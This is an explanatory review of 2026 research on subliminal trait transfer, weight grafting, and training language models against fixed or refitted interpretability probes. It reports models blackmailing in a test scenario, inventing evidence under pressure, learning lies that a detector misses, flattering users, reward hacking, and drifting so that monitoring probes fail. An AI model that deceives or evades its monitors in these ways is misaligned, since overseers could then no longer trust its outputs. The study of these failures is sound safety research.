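Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, repeated the main experiment with open models such as Qwen2.5 7B. To make a teacher, they told Qwen in a system prompt that it loved cats, for example. They had the teacher continue sequences of numbers and removed any output that referred to the animal. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen on 10,000 of the remaining examples, without the prompt, and asked it 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" This student tended to name the teacher's animal. In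 a similar experiment with wolves, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, raised the share of Qwen's answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9 percent to as much as 50.4 percent.

Blank and colleagues traced the effect to a direction in activation space. In the teacher, this direction was the difference between Qwen's mean activations with the cat prompt and with a neutral one. When they removed it from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student gained almost none of the preference. Training on the original numbers shifted the student's activations along a closely matching direction, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the student's new preference.

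The student already represents cats in the same place as the teacher, so it doesn't learn what a cat is from the numbers. Imitating the teacher's numbers pushes its activations the same way. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives a similar explanation, in which both models need the same internal structures linking a bias to its effect on the numbers.

Models with different starting weights lack that link. Blank and colleagues steered Qwen and another model, OLMo 3 7B, each along its own direction for a trait. Steering usually made a model better at predicting numbers from a teacher built on the same model, but it made OLMo worse at predicting numbers from a Qwen teacher. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested transfer between models directly, using a teacher that could count letters with 97.6 percent accuracy. A student with the same base model improved at counting after training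 on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, though it stayed far below the teacher. A student built on Nemotron, a different base model, went from 9.8 percent before training to 9.5 percent after.

Traits can transfer imprecisely even when the teacher and student start from the same weights. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student sometimes gains a related trait more strongly than it gains the teacher's own.

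### The theorem about one small step

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why a shared start matters. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) derive a version for networks with two sets of outputs. The basic argument is short if the student learns by reducing the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's.

Suppose both models start with the same weights, and the teacher takes one small training step towards a trait, changing its weights by Δ. Let J be a table of how much each output on some unrelated input changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs on that input then change by about JΔ. The student still has the old weights, so JΔ is also the gap that it has to close. One training step of size η changes its weights by

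δ = η JᵀJΔ

To see whether the student moves in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes weight by weight and add up the results:

δ · Δ = η |JΔ|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. The teacher's step was in the direction that improved its performance on the trait fastest, so any small step that has a positive overlap with it also improves the student's performance.

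For example, suppose the models have two weights and one output, and J is (2, −1). The teacher's step is (0.2, 0.1), which raises its output by 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. With η = 0.1, the student's step is 0.1 × 0.3 × (2, −1), or (0.06, −0.03). The student's second weight moves in the opposite direction to the teacher's, but the dot product of the two steps is positive (0.012 − 0.003 = 0.009), so the student still moves somewhat towards the teacher.

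The theorem assumes identical starting weights and steps small enough for straight-line approximations to hold. The overlap can still be zero under the theorem if the teacher's change doesn't affect the outputs that the student copies. If the starting weights differed, the gap between the models' outputs would mostly reflect how they differed before the teacher learned the trait, and the student's own J would turn that gap into a different change in its weights.

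The theorem doesn't guarantee that the overlap stays positive over the many steps of real training. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether it does in a small image classifier, following one of the original experiments. The network had ten outputs for handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits using only the first ten. The student, with the same starting weights, saw only random noise and learned to match the teacher's three extra outputs.

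Across 100 seeds, the student then classified real digits with an average accuracy of 55.3 percent, although it had never trained on a digit or a label. Guessing would give about 10 percent. On average, the student's training steps pointed only very slightly towards better digit recognition, with a cosine of 0.0075, but 78 percent of them pointed that way. When Kitkana and Arora removed that small component from each step, accuracy fell to 10.1 percent, but the student still matched the three extra outputs as well as before.

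The teacher's weights can also move too far from the shared start for the straight-line approximation to hold. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) found that students of small classifiers first improved and then got worse as the teacher's weights moved further away.

### How much the two models need to share

For language models, a "shared start" usually means the same trained model, not just the same random weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) separated these cases in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using versions of Pythia-160m. They trained students on numbers from teachers that preferred a certain animal, and compared them with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

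| What teacher and student share | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same trained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Random starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not random starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Some transfer therefore still occurs when the starting weights differ, contrary to what earlier failures suggested, but it is much weaker. Most of the advantage comes from sharing the trained model. In a second family of models, based on OLMo, pairs that shared random starting weights but not training data showed no clear advantage over pairs that shared neither.

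The weak transfer between seeds also suggests that seeds change more than where a network stores information, as Mehrer and colleagues found in image classifiers. If two networks differed only in the order of their neurons, they would give the same outputs and respond to training in the same way, so the preference would transfer fully.

Some of the transfer may not depend on hidden structure. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that appeared about as often as in the teacher's output. When the teacher and student were the same model, these numbers preserved 40 to 92 percent of the transfer in Pythia but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo. When the student instead saw the teacher's probability for every possible next word, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage, probably because those probabilities include one for the animal's name. In a version limited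 to the teacher's most likely words, removing animal names almost eliminated transfer from Pythia-160m to the larger Pythia-410m.

Subliminal learning can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained the student in their wolf experiment with Qwen's standard system prompt. When they removed that prompt for testing, mentions of wolves fell from 50.4 to 12.9 percent. The effect also depended on the size of the LoRA adapter and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues got transfer in Pythia-160m while training all the weights, so adapters aren't essential, but the right settings seem to vary by model.

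A readout calculated from a base model can be useful in a student that starts from the same weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies the trait a student has acquired by comparing the change in its weights with directions for words calculated from the base model. Those directions could be calculated before the student's training begins. This is a limited exception to the genome's problem, because the student acquires a new preference for a concept the base model had already learned.

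### Grafting beliefs onto a later version

Shared weights also let developers move learned changes directly. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, grafted beliefs from a base model, which has only learned to predict text, onto versions that had been through post-training, the later stage that produces a chat assistant. They fine-tuned the base model on invented documents, recorded how its weights changed, and added the same change to the finished assistant:

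grafted model = assistant + (base after documents − base before)

If a weight is 1.0 in the base model, 1.2 after training on the documents, and 1.3 in the assistant, grafting adds the 0.2 change to the assistant's 1.3 to get 1.5. This doesn't require locating the belief, because the change applies to the same numbered weights in both versions.

In the main experiments, the documents described AI models with unusual habits, such as promoting themselves or bringing up animal welfare, and mentioned invented companies and people. The table compares grafting with fine-tuning the assistant directly on the same documents. All scores are out of 100. The middle column measures how much more the model believes in real things than in other made-up ones, so a fall means it has become more likely to accept made-up things as real.

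| Model | Belief in the documents' inventions | Real things minus other made-up things | Intended habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, unchanged | 25.1 | 87.4 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3 14B, direct | 95.1 | 31.4 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3 14B, grafted | 98.1 | 69.7 | 53.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, unchanged | 38.5 | 78.0 | 27.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, direct | 94.8 | 22.6 | 74.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, grafted | 97.8 | 66.1 | 42.5 |

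The beliefs transferred very well, and grafting did less damage to unrelated beliefs. The habits transferred less completely, especially in Llama. Grafting also worked on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion weights. In OLMo 3 32B, a single change learned before post-training worked on every later checkpoint the researchers tried, including ones from reinforcement learning. On the final instruction-following version, the animal-welfare habit scored 42.4 after grafting and 57.0 after direct training.

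A graft can fail at its normal strength. The researchers trained Qwen's base model on conversations containing bad medical advice, which makes some models behave badly in unrelated conversations. Grafting the resulting weight change onto the assistant produced such behaviour in only 0.13 percent of answers, compared with 15 percent when the assistant was trained directly. Multiplying the change by three raised the graft's rate to 15.8 percent. The change still worked in the assistant, but post-training had apparently weakened its effect.

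Learned content may also fade if the model keeps training. Nutter and colleagues tested versions of Nemotron, with 120 billion weights, that other researchers had trained on documents about good values before post-training. This training had reduced the blackmail rate from 19 percent to 0 in a scenario that tempts the model to commit it. After the first stage of post-training, the rate rose to 31.5 percent, compared with 37 percent without the documents. When the researchers instead added the change produced by the document training after that stage, the rate was 1.2 percent. This is promising for moving learned values between versions, but teaching a value early doesn't guarantee that it will last.

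### Rerunning a recorded seed

Training is a series of arithmetic steps, so two runs with identical starting weights, data, code and rounding produce exactly the same model. A developer could therefore train a model, find its honesty direction, and know where that direction will be before repeating the run. In that sense, the developer could specify the readout before learning, which a genome can't do.

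Repeating a seed doesn't always recreate the same model. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) retrained a one-billion-weight model twice from its original seed, with the same code, data order and starting weights but different hardware and software. They then gave copies of every model, including models trained from other seeds, the same safety training and compared how often each copy refused each of 3,212 prompts. The correlation was 0.985 between copies of one trained model, 0.844 between reruns of the same seed and 0.814 between different seeds. Even the two reruns on the same kind of hardware reached only 0.851. These correlations don't show whether the reruns store concepts in the same places.

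Developers can remove this remaining randomness. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), the software's deterministic mode made fine-tuning exactly repeatable with no added overhead, at least in small experiments. But training in this mode diverged from ordinary training within the first few steps, so a developer who wants to repeat a run exactly must have used the mode for the original run too. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact repetition in large models a solvable engineering problem and cites fully reproducible reinforcement learning as an example.

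An exact rerun only produces a model the developer already has and could copy much more cheaply. A rerun becomes useful when the developer wants to change something, for example by using the honesty readout to reward honest thoughts from the start. That reward would change the weights, so the second run would no longer repeat the first.

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of an image classifier, altered one slightly, and trained both with identical data and arithmetic. To see how much the change mattered, they measured the barrier between the finished networks, which is the largest extra error along a straight line from one set of weights to the other. If the networks have errors of 0.2 and 0.4, for example, the expected error halfway between them is 0.3. If the actual error there is 1.5, the barrier is at least 1.2.

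Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to create a large barrier. Reordering the neurons to match as closely as possible didn't remove it, so the networks probably differed in more than how they arranged the same features. The same small change had much less effect after 0.5 percent of training, and halfway through, only very large changes created a barrier.

A readout that only records activations wouldn't cause this problem, as long as it left the arithmetic unchanged. A readout that affects training early on probably would, and the direction from the first run might then be wrong. The developer could search the second run for the new direction and use it in a third run, but that would be another change, and repeating the process might never settle on one direction. Switching on the readout late in training would be safer, but then the developer could load a checkpoint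 from the first run and continue from there instead of repeating the run.

### When branches from one checkpoint stay compatible

Before Kwok and colleagues, Frankle and colleagues (2020) studied this kind of branching by splitting training into branches that saw the data in different orders. According to the summary in *Task Vector Descent* (2026), the finished branches had no significant barrier between them if they split after an early period of shared training.

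Language models often behave this way after their initial training. *Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned four branches of a three-billion-weight version of Qwen and found no barrier between any two. *Model Merging* (2026) suggests that this is partly because initial training has already fixed what each neuron does. Models trained from separate random starts are harder to connect. Li and Shen (2026) had to learn a transformation for each of two such models before connecting them with almost no barrier (*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*).

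More shared training doesn't always lead to smaller barriers. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps. On two of the five tasks, the last checkpoint produced the largest barriers after a small change. They saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned OLMo on maths problems. They suspect that very long training can make a model brittle, but they didn't establish the cause.

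The absence of a barrier suggests that the same neurons still do similar jobs in each branch, which is encouraging for a developer who wants to reuse a concept's location. A readout may still become less accurate, since even light fine-tuning can damage a probe. If neither branch had learned a concept when they separated, they inherit no location for it, so the developer would have to look for it in each branch.

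## Training a model against a fixed probe and against a refitted one

Most of the probes described so far only measure a model, and when one fails, it is because something else changed the model, such as fine-tuning or a new release. A developer can also use a probe's score to train the model. This training changes the activations that the score depends on, so it may break the probe.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon et al., 2026) compares training a model against a fixed probe with training it against a probe that is refitted as the model changes. Developers who use a fixed probe must choose one direction in advance, as a genome would have to, whereas a refitted probe can follow the concept if its direction in the model shifts.

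### The training loop

The main experiments aimed to make two models less harmful: Mistral 7B Instruct, an early chat model without built-in moderation, and Llama 3 8B Instruct, after the researchers had removed its tendency to refuse harmful requests. They fitted probes to one layer's activations, using 750 harmful and 750 benign answers from a public dataset, and gave every token the label of its whole answer. Each probe gives a token a score z and classifies it as harmful if z is above zero.

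The researchers then repeated four steps up to 50 times:

1. The model writes answers to eight harmful and eight benign prompts.
2. The probe scores the activations at every token of those answers.
3. Training changes the model's weights to lower the scores.
4. The researchers leave the probe alone, adjust it from its current settings, or discard it and train a new one from scratch.

Adjusting the probe and retraining it both use the original 1,500 labelled answers. The changed model processes these answers again to produce up-to-date activations, and the labels stay the same.

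In step 3, training reduces this quantity:

loss = average of max(0, 1 + z) + β × drift

The first part penalises any token that scores above −1. If three tokens score 2, −0.5 and −3, their penalties are 3, 0.5 and 0, and the average is about 1.17. The second part, weighted by β, measures how far the model's predictions on ordinary conversations have moved from the original model's, and is meant to protect the model's other abilities. Neither part describes a good answer to a harmful request.

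The researchers also tried groups of 16 probes. A token counts as harmful if any probe in the group gives it a positive score. In the main version, the activations first pass through a small nonlinear layer, so the boundary between harmful and benign can curve.

### Lower scores without better behaviour

With fixed probes, the penalty fell to zero, but the models still helped with many harmful requests. The table shows an automated judge's harmfulness scores, from 0 to 1, for answers to 40 requests not used in training.

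| Model and probe | Before training | Fixed | Adjusted | Retrained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, one linear probe | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Mistral, 16 nonlinear probes | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Llama, one linear probe | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Llama, 16 nonlinear probes | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

Refitting made a large difference in every row, but neither way of refitting was consistently better. The original Llama, with its refusals intact, scored 0.09. Training on 750 pairs of harmful and benign answers with DPO, a standard method that doesn't use activations, lowered Mistral's score to 0.15 but the altered Llama's only to 0.52.

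Each figure comes from the checkpoint that was least harmful on a separate set of prompts, among those that kept at least 95 percent of the model's average score on three tests of general ability. Because this limit applied to the average, a single score could fall by more than 5 percent. With 16 adjusted probes, for example, Llama's score for following instructions dropped from 0.58 to 0.51, while its maths score rose.

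The fixed probe failed because training moved all the activations in the same direction. Suppose harmful answers score 2 and benign ones −2. If training lowers every score by 3, they score −1 and −5, and the penalty is zero for both. The model can still write the same harmful text. The two groups are as far apart as before, so the probe still ranks them correctly, but its threshold is in the wrong place. Shire and Kim saw similar threshold failures after ordinary model updates, but in this experiment the training objective directly rewarded the shift.

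When the researchers refitted the probe after every step, its direction turned by up to about 90 degrees during training. This shows how far a probe may have to move to remain a useful training signal. It doesn't prove that the concept's own direction turned that far, because several directions can separate the same labelled examples.

Linear probes trained from scratch could still easily detect harmfulness after the models were trained. Their AUC was 0.88 on the original Mistral and 0.87 or 0.85 on the versions trained against refitted probes. For Llama, it was 0.89 on the original and 0.90 or 0.87 on those versions. New probes did about equally well on the models trained against fixed probes.

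The answers were less impressive than the harmfulness scores suggest. The models in the adjusted group explicitly refused at most 1 percent of harmful requests. Llama answered a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a recipe for a "bomb dish" with chicken fajitas. Other answers seemed to comply but contained nothing usable, and many, especially from Mistral, were repetitive or garbled. Garbled answers are harmless, so they pass a harmfulness probe as well as polite refusals do.

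The improvement was also easy to undo by accident. After further training on 400 ordinary conversations, the Llama version trained with 16 adjusted probes went from 0.09 to 0.83 on the harmfulness scale. The original Llama, trained to refuse in the usual way, barely changed. Libon and colleagues suggest that their training made only a small change to the weights, which later training overrode, but they didn't test this.

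### Honesty under pressure

In the honesty experiment, Libon and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a model that reasons before it answers. They fitted probes to 16 of its layers, using examples of honest answers and of answers in which a model had lied because it was told to. The loop was otherwise much the same, with up to 30 rounds.

They tested the result on 100 prompts that press the model to contradict its answer to a plain question. In one, a user asks for a forceful article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, with evidence from whistleblowers. The original Qwen invented a declassified memo and a secret congressional hearing. A version trained against probes offered to help structure an argument but still stated that the animal was real.

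The share of answers that didn't contradict the model's stated belief rose from 47 percent to 63 percent with one linear probe per layer, 70 percent with groups of 16 nonlinear probes, and 75 percent with groups of 16 linear probes. The model kept its general ability, and its answers were coherent and relevant.

These experiments used only refitted probes, so they don't show whether a fixed probe would have done worse. The researchers also chose each checkpoint by its honesty on the same 100 prompts they used to report results, which probably makes the gains look somewhat larger than they are.

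Fresh probes still separated honest from dishonest answers in the trained models, with AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99 on examples like those used for fitting. On the pressure test, probes fitted to the same kind of examples reached only 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards. Lying on instruction and giving in to pressure seem to be rather different inside the model. Training on instructed lying still improved honesty under pressure, but a developer using such a probe to check for lies under pressure would miss many of them.

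### From finding the concept to labelling it

The fixed probe resembles an inborn circuit wired to a learned concept, because both keep reading the same place while learning continues. The researchers fitted the probe to the model's own activations just before training began, an advantage no genome has. Even so, the probe became useless as a training signal within 50 steps.

Training changed Mistral's weights specifically to lower the fixed probe's score, and the activations changed accordingly. An inborn circuit in a brain might face only the slower drift that comes with ordinary learning. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a fixed readout can fail as a training signal, but weaker evidence about how quickly an inborn circuit would become inaccurate.

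Refitting the probe resembles the way innate signals, such as the taste of food, keep correcting an animal's learned responses. Mistral has no comparable signal to correct it when it writes a harmful paragraph, so the developers have to supply labelled examples. In these experiments, they supplied the same 1,500 each time.

By refitting the probe on the labelled answers, developers can find the model's representation of harmfulness again wherever training moves it, as long as the model still distinguishes harmful answers from harmless ones. But those labels still define the concept, so the developers depend on them being right. Byrnes's updating dilemma then applies to the labels, since fixed labels can't cover new situations and new labels may contain new mistakes.

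The labels were already imperfect because every token got the label of its whole answer, so harmless words in a harmful answer counted as harmful. When Llama reinterpreted a request about bombs as a request for a dessert, a fresh probe scored the recipe as mostly benign but gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". A probe trained this way partly detects topics that tend to accompany harm.

Wrong labels can do more damage when training rewards whatever they miss. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) simulated reviewers who prefer a pleasing lie unless a detector flags it. They trained the detector on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, then used it to label pairs of truthful and deceptive answers. A truthful answer was worth 1, a detected lie −1 and an undetected lie 2.

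An undetected lie gets a reward of 2 and a detected one gets −1, so if the detector catches half of all lies, the average reward for lying is 0.5, which is less than the reward for telling the truth. But a model that learns to tell only the lies the detector misses can get 2 each time. In some runs with reinforcement learning, where the model tries out its own answers, more than 85 percent of the final answers were deceptive. The same method produced honest models when the detector caught enough lies or when a strong penalty kept the model close to its starting point. DPO, which learns from existing pairs of answers and explores less, kept deception below 25 percent at realistic detection rates.

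Cundy and Gleave used the detector only to label the data before this training, so changes in the model's activations during training couldn't affect the labels. The failures came from lies that the detector had labelled favourably, not from where the model represented the concept.

### The case against training on interpretability signals

Many alignment researchers think developers should never train on such signals. Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) quotes two well-known statements of this view. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. In 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called the practice "the Most Forbidden Technique" and argued that developers should train only on a model's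 final output and reserve the tools that examine its thinking for detecting misbehavior.

The reason for keeping a probe out of training is similar to the reason for keeping exam questions out of lessons. If the probe isn't used in training, a low score is independent evidence that the model is honest. Once training has pushed the score down, a low score could mean either that the model is honest or that the probe no longer detects dishonesty.

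The dispute became more practical in early 2026, when critics objected to work by Goodfire, an interpretability company. Goodfire compares current training to an extremely expensive lottery ticket and wants to use interpretability to make the results intentional. Supporters of this research reply that all training uses some imperfect measure of good behaviour, and that only experiments can show whether measures based on a model's internals are worse.

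Libon and colleagues accept part of the objection. As the critics predicted, the model trained against a fixed probe got a perfect score and continued its harmful behaviour. But they argue that training against refitted probes improved behaviour and left the concept readable, which is evidence against a complete ban. They also trained fresh probes and tested them on datasets they had not used for training or evaluation, and the AUC changed by no more than 0.02.

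This is a good answer to the claim that developers will quickly lose the ability to read a model, but a less complete answer to the exam argument. A fresh probe can check for the kinds of harm or dishonesty that someone has labelled, though training could still hide a kind nobody has thought to label. The models were also fairly small, and the training was short.

Some researchers worry more about refitted probes than about fixed ones. Training against a fixed probe may spoil only that probe, but refitting the probe every few steps pushes the model to become unreadable by any probe of that type. Libon and colleagues saw little sign of this, though some later layers became harder to read with probes retrained from scratch.

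In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained a network to tell land birds from water birds using photos in which every land bird had a land background and every water bird a water background. To stop the network from relying on the background, they used pictures of the same birds in both settings to find the direction that represented the background inside the network, then penalised any effect that direction had on the answer. When they kept the direction fixed, the network began to store the background along a different one. When they recalculated it every 50 steps, it kept up with the change, and accuracy on the most difficult combination of bird and background rose from about 85 to 95 percent.

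With some forms of the penalty, however, recalculating the direction led the final layer to stop representing the background, and even a newly trained nonlinear probe couldn't detect it there. This is harmless for a bird classifier, which doesn't need the background. The loss would be more serious if the concept were deception and the developers wanted to keep checking for it.

Fel and colleagues therefore propose five levels of monitoring. At the first, the original probe still works. The second requires a new linear probe at the same layer, and the third requires a new nonlinear one. At the fourth, developers have to look in another layer, and at the fifth they need a separate model to judge the text. The AUCs Libon and colleagues report are mostly evidence for the second level, although they come from whichever layer worked best.

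### Results that depend on the detector

Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz are right about training language models in the straightforward way, but he doesn't think the argument applies to brains. On his account, a reward such as sympathy depends on what a person believes but directly changes only their desires. A separate process keeps the beliefs accurate by comparing them with what happens, so the reward can't directly corrupt the beliefs it depends on. In a language model, the same weights support both beliefs and desires, so there is no such separation.

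Developers can create a similar separation by keeping an unchanged copy of the original model. The model in training writes an answer, the copy processes that answer, and a fixed probe scores the copy's activations. A harmful paragraph that scores 2 will still score 2 if the trained model's activations shift, so training can change the score only by changing what the model writes.

Fel and colleagues tried this in the harmlessness setting Libon and colleagues used. They trained the model with reinforcement learning, computing the reward from a fixed difference-of-means direction read on a frozen copy. At the same level of general ability, the model became less harmful than with the continuously updated probes they tested, and probes remained more reliable afterwards. So a readout can stay fixed if the network it reads also stays fixed. The comparison changed the training method as well as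 the probe, so it is hard to say how much the frozen copy contributed by itself.

*Features as Rewards* used the same arrangement to reduce false claims by Gemma 3 12B. The complete system reduced them by 58 percent, but that figure includes the effect of probes that kept running after training and prompted the model to correct itself. Without those probes, the trained model made 10 percent fewer false claims. The probes that had supplied the reward worked about as well on the trained model as on the frozen copy, although this check used a single training run. This study and the one by Fel and colleagues both come from Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the approach.

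A frozen copy doesn't correct bad labels. Byrnes acknowledges a related weakness in his account of the brain. If a person or an AI happens to find a form of deception that the detector misses, the reward will reinforce it, even though the reward can't change the detector. The undetected lies in Cundy and Gleave's experiments are an example.

A fixed probe can also stay accurate when it is used during training. Fel and colleagues trained OLMo 3 7B on pairs of better and worse answers, which normally made it more likely to give up its answer when a user objected. An automated judge found this flattery in fewer than 1 percent of the examples, and removing examples that a probe had picked out hardly helped. But penalising the model's reliance on a flattery direction prevented most of the increase, whether the researchers fixed the direction or recalculated it. The original direction's AUC fell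 only from 0.981 to 0.931.

In other experiments, the results depended largely on how training used the probe's score. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, found that the original probe stayed more useful when its scores were used to rank pairs of answers than when they were used as a direct penalty. Fresh probes worked well after both methods. Fel and colleagues similarly report that a direct penalty badly damaged the original detector in experiments on reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without properly doing the task.

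The probe's design also matters. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), simple probes that averaged activations or read only the last token became unreliable as the model's answers grew longer during training. A probe design from Google DeepMind's work on Gemini gives more weight to the most relevant tokens and was less affected by the change in length. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which trained a model to write tasks, reports that a probe can classify test examples accurately and still provide almost no training signal if it gives nearly the same score to everything the model currently writes.
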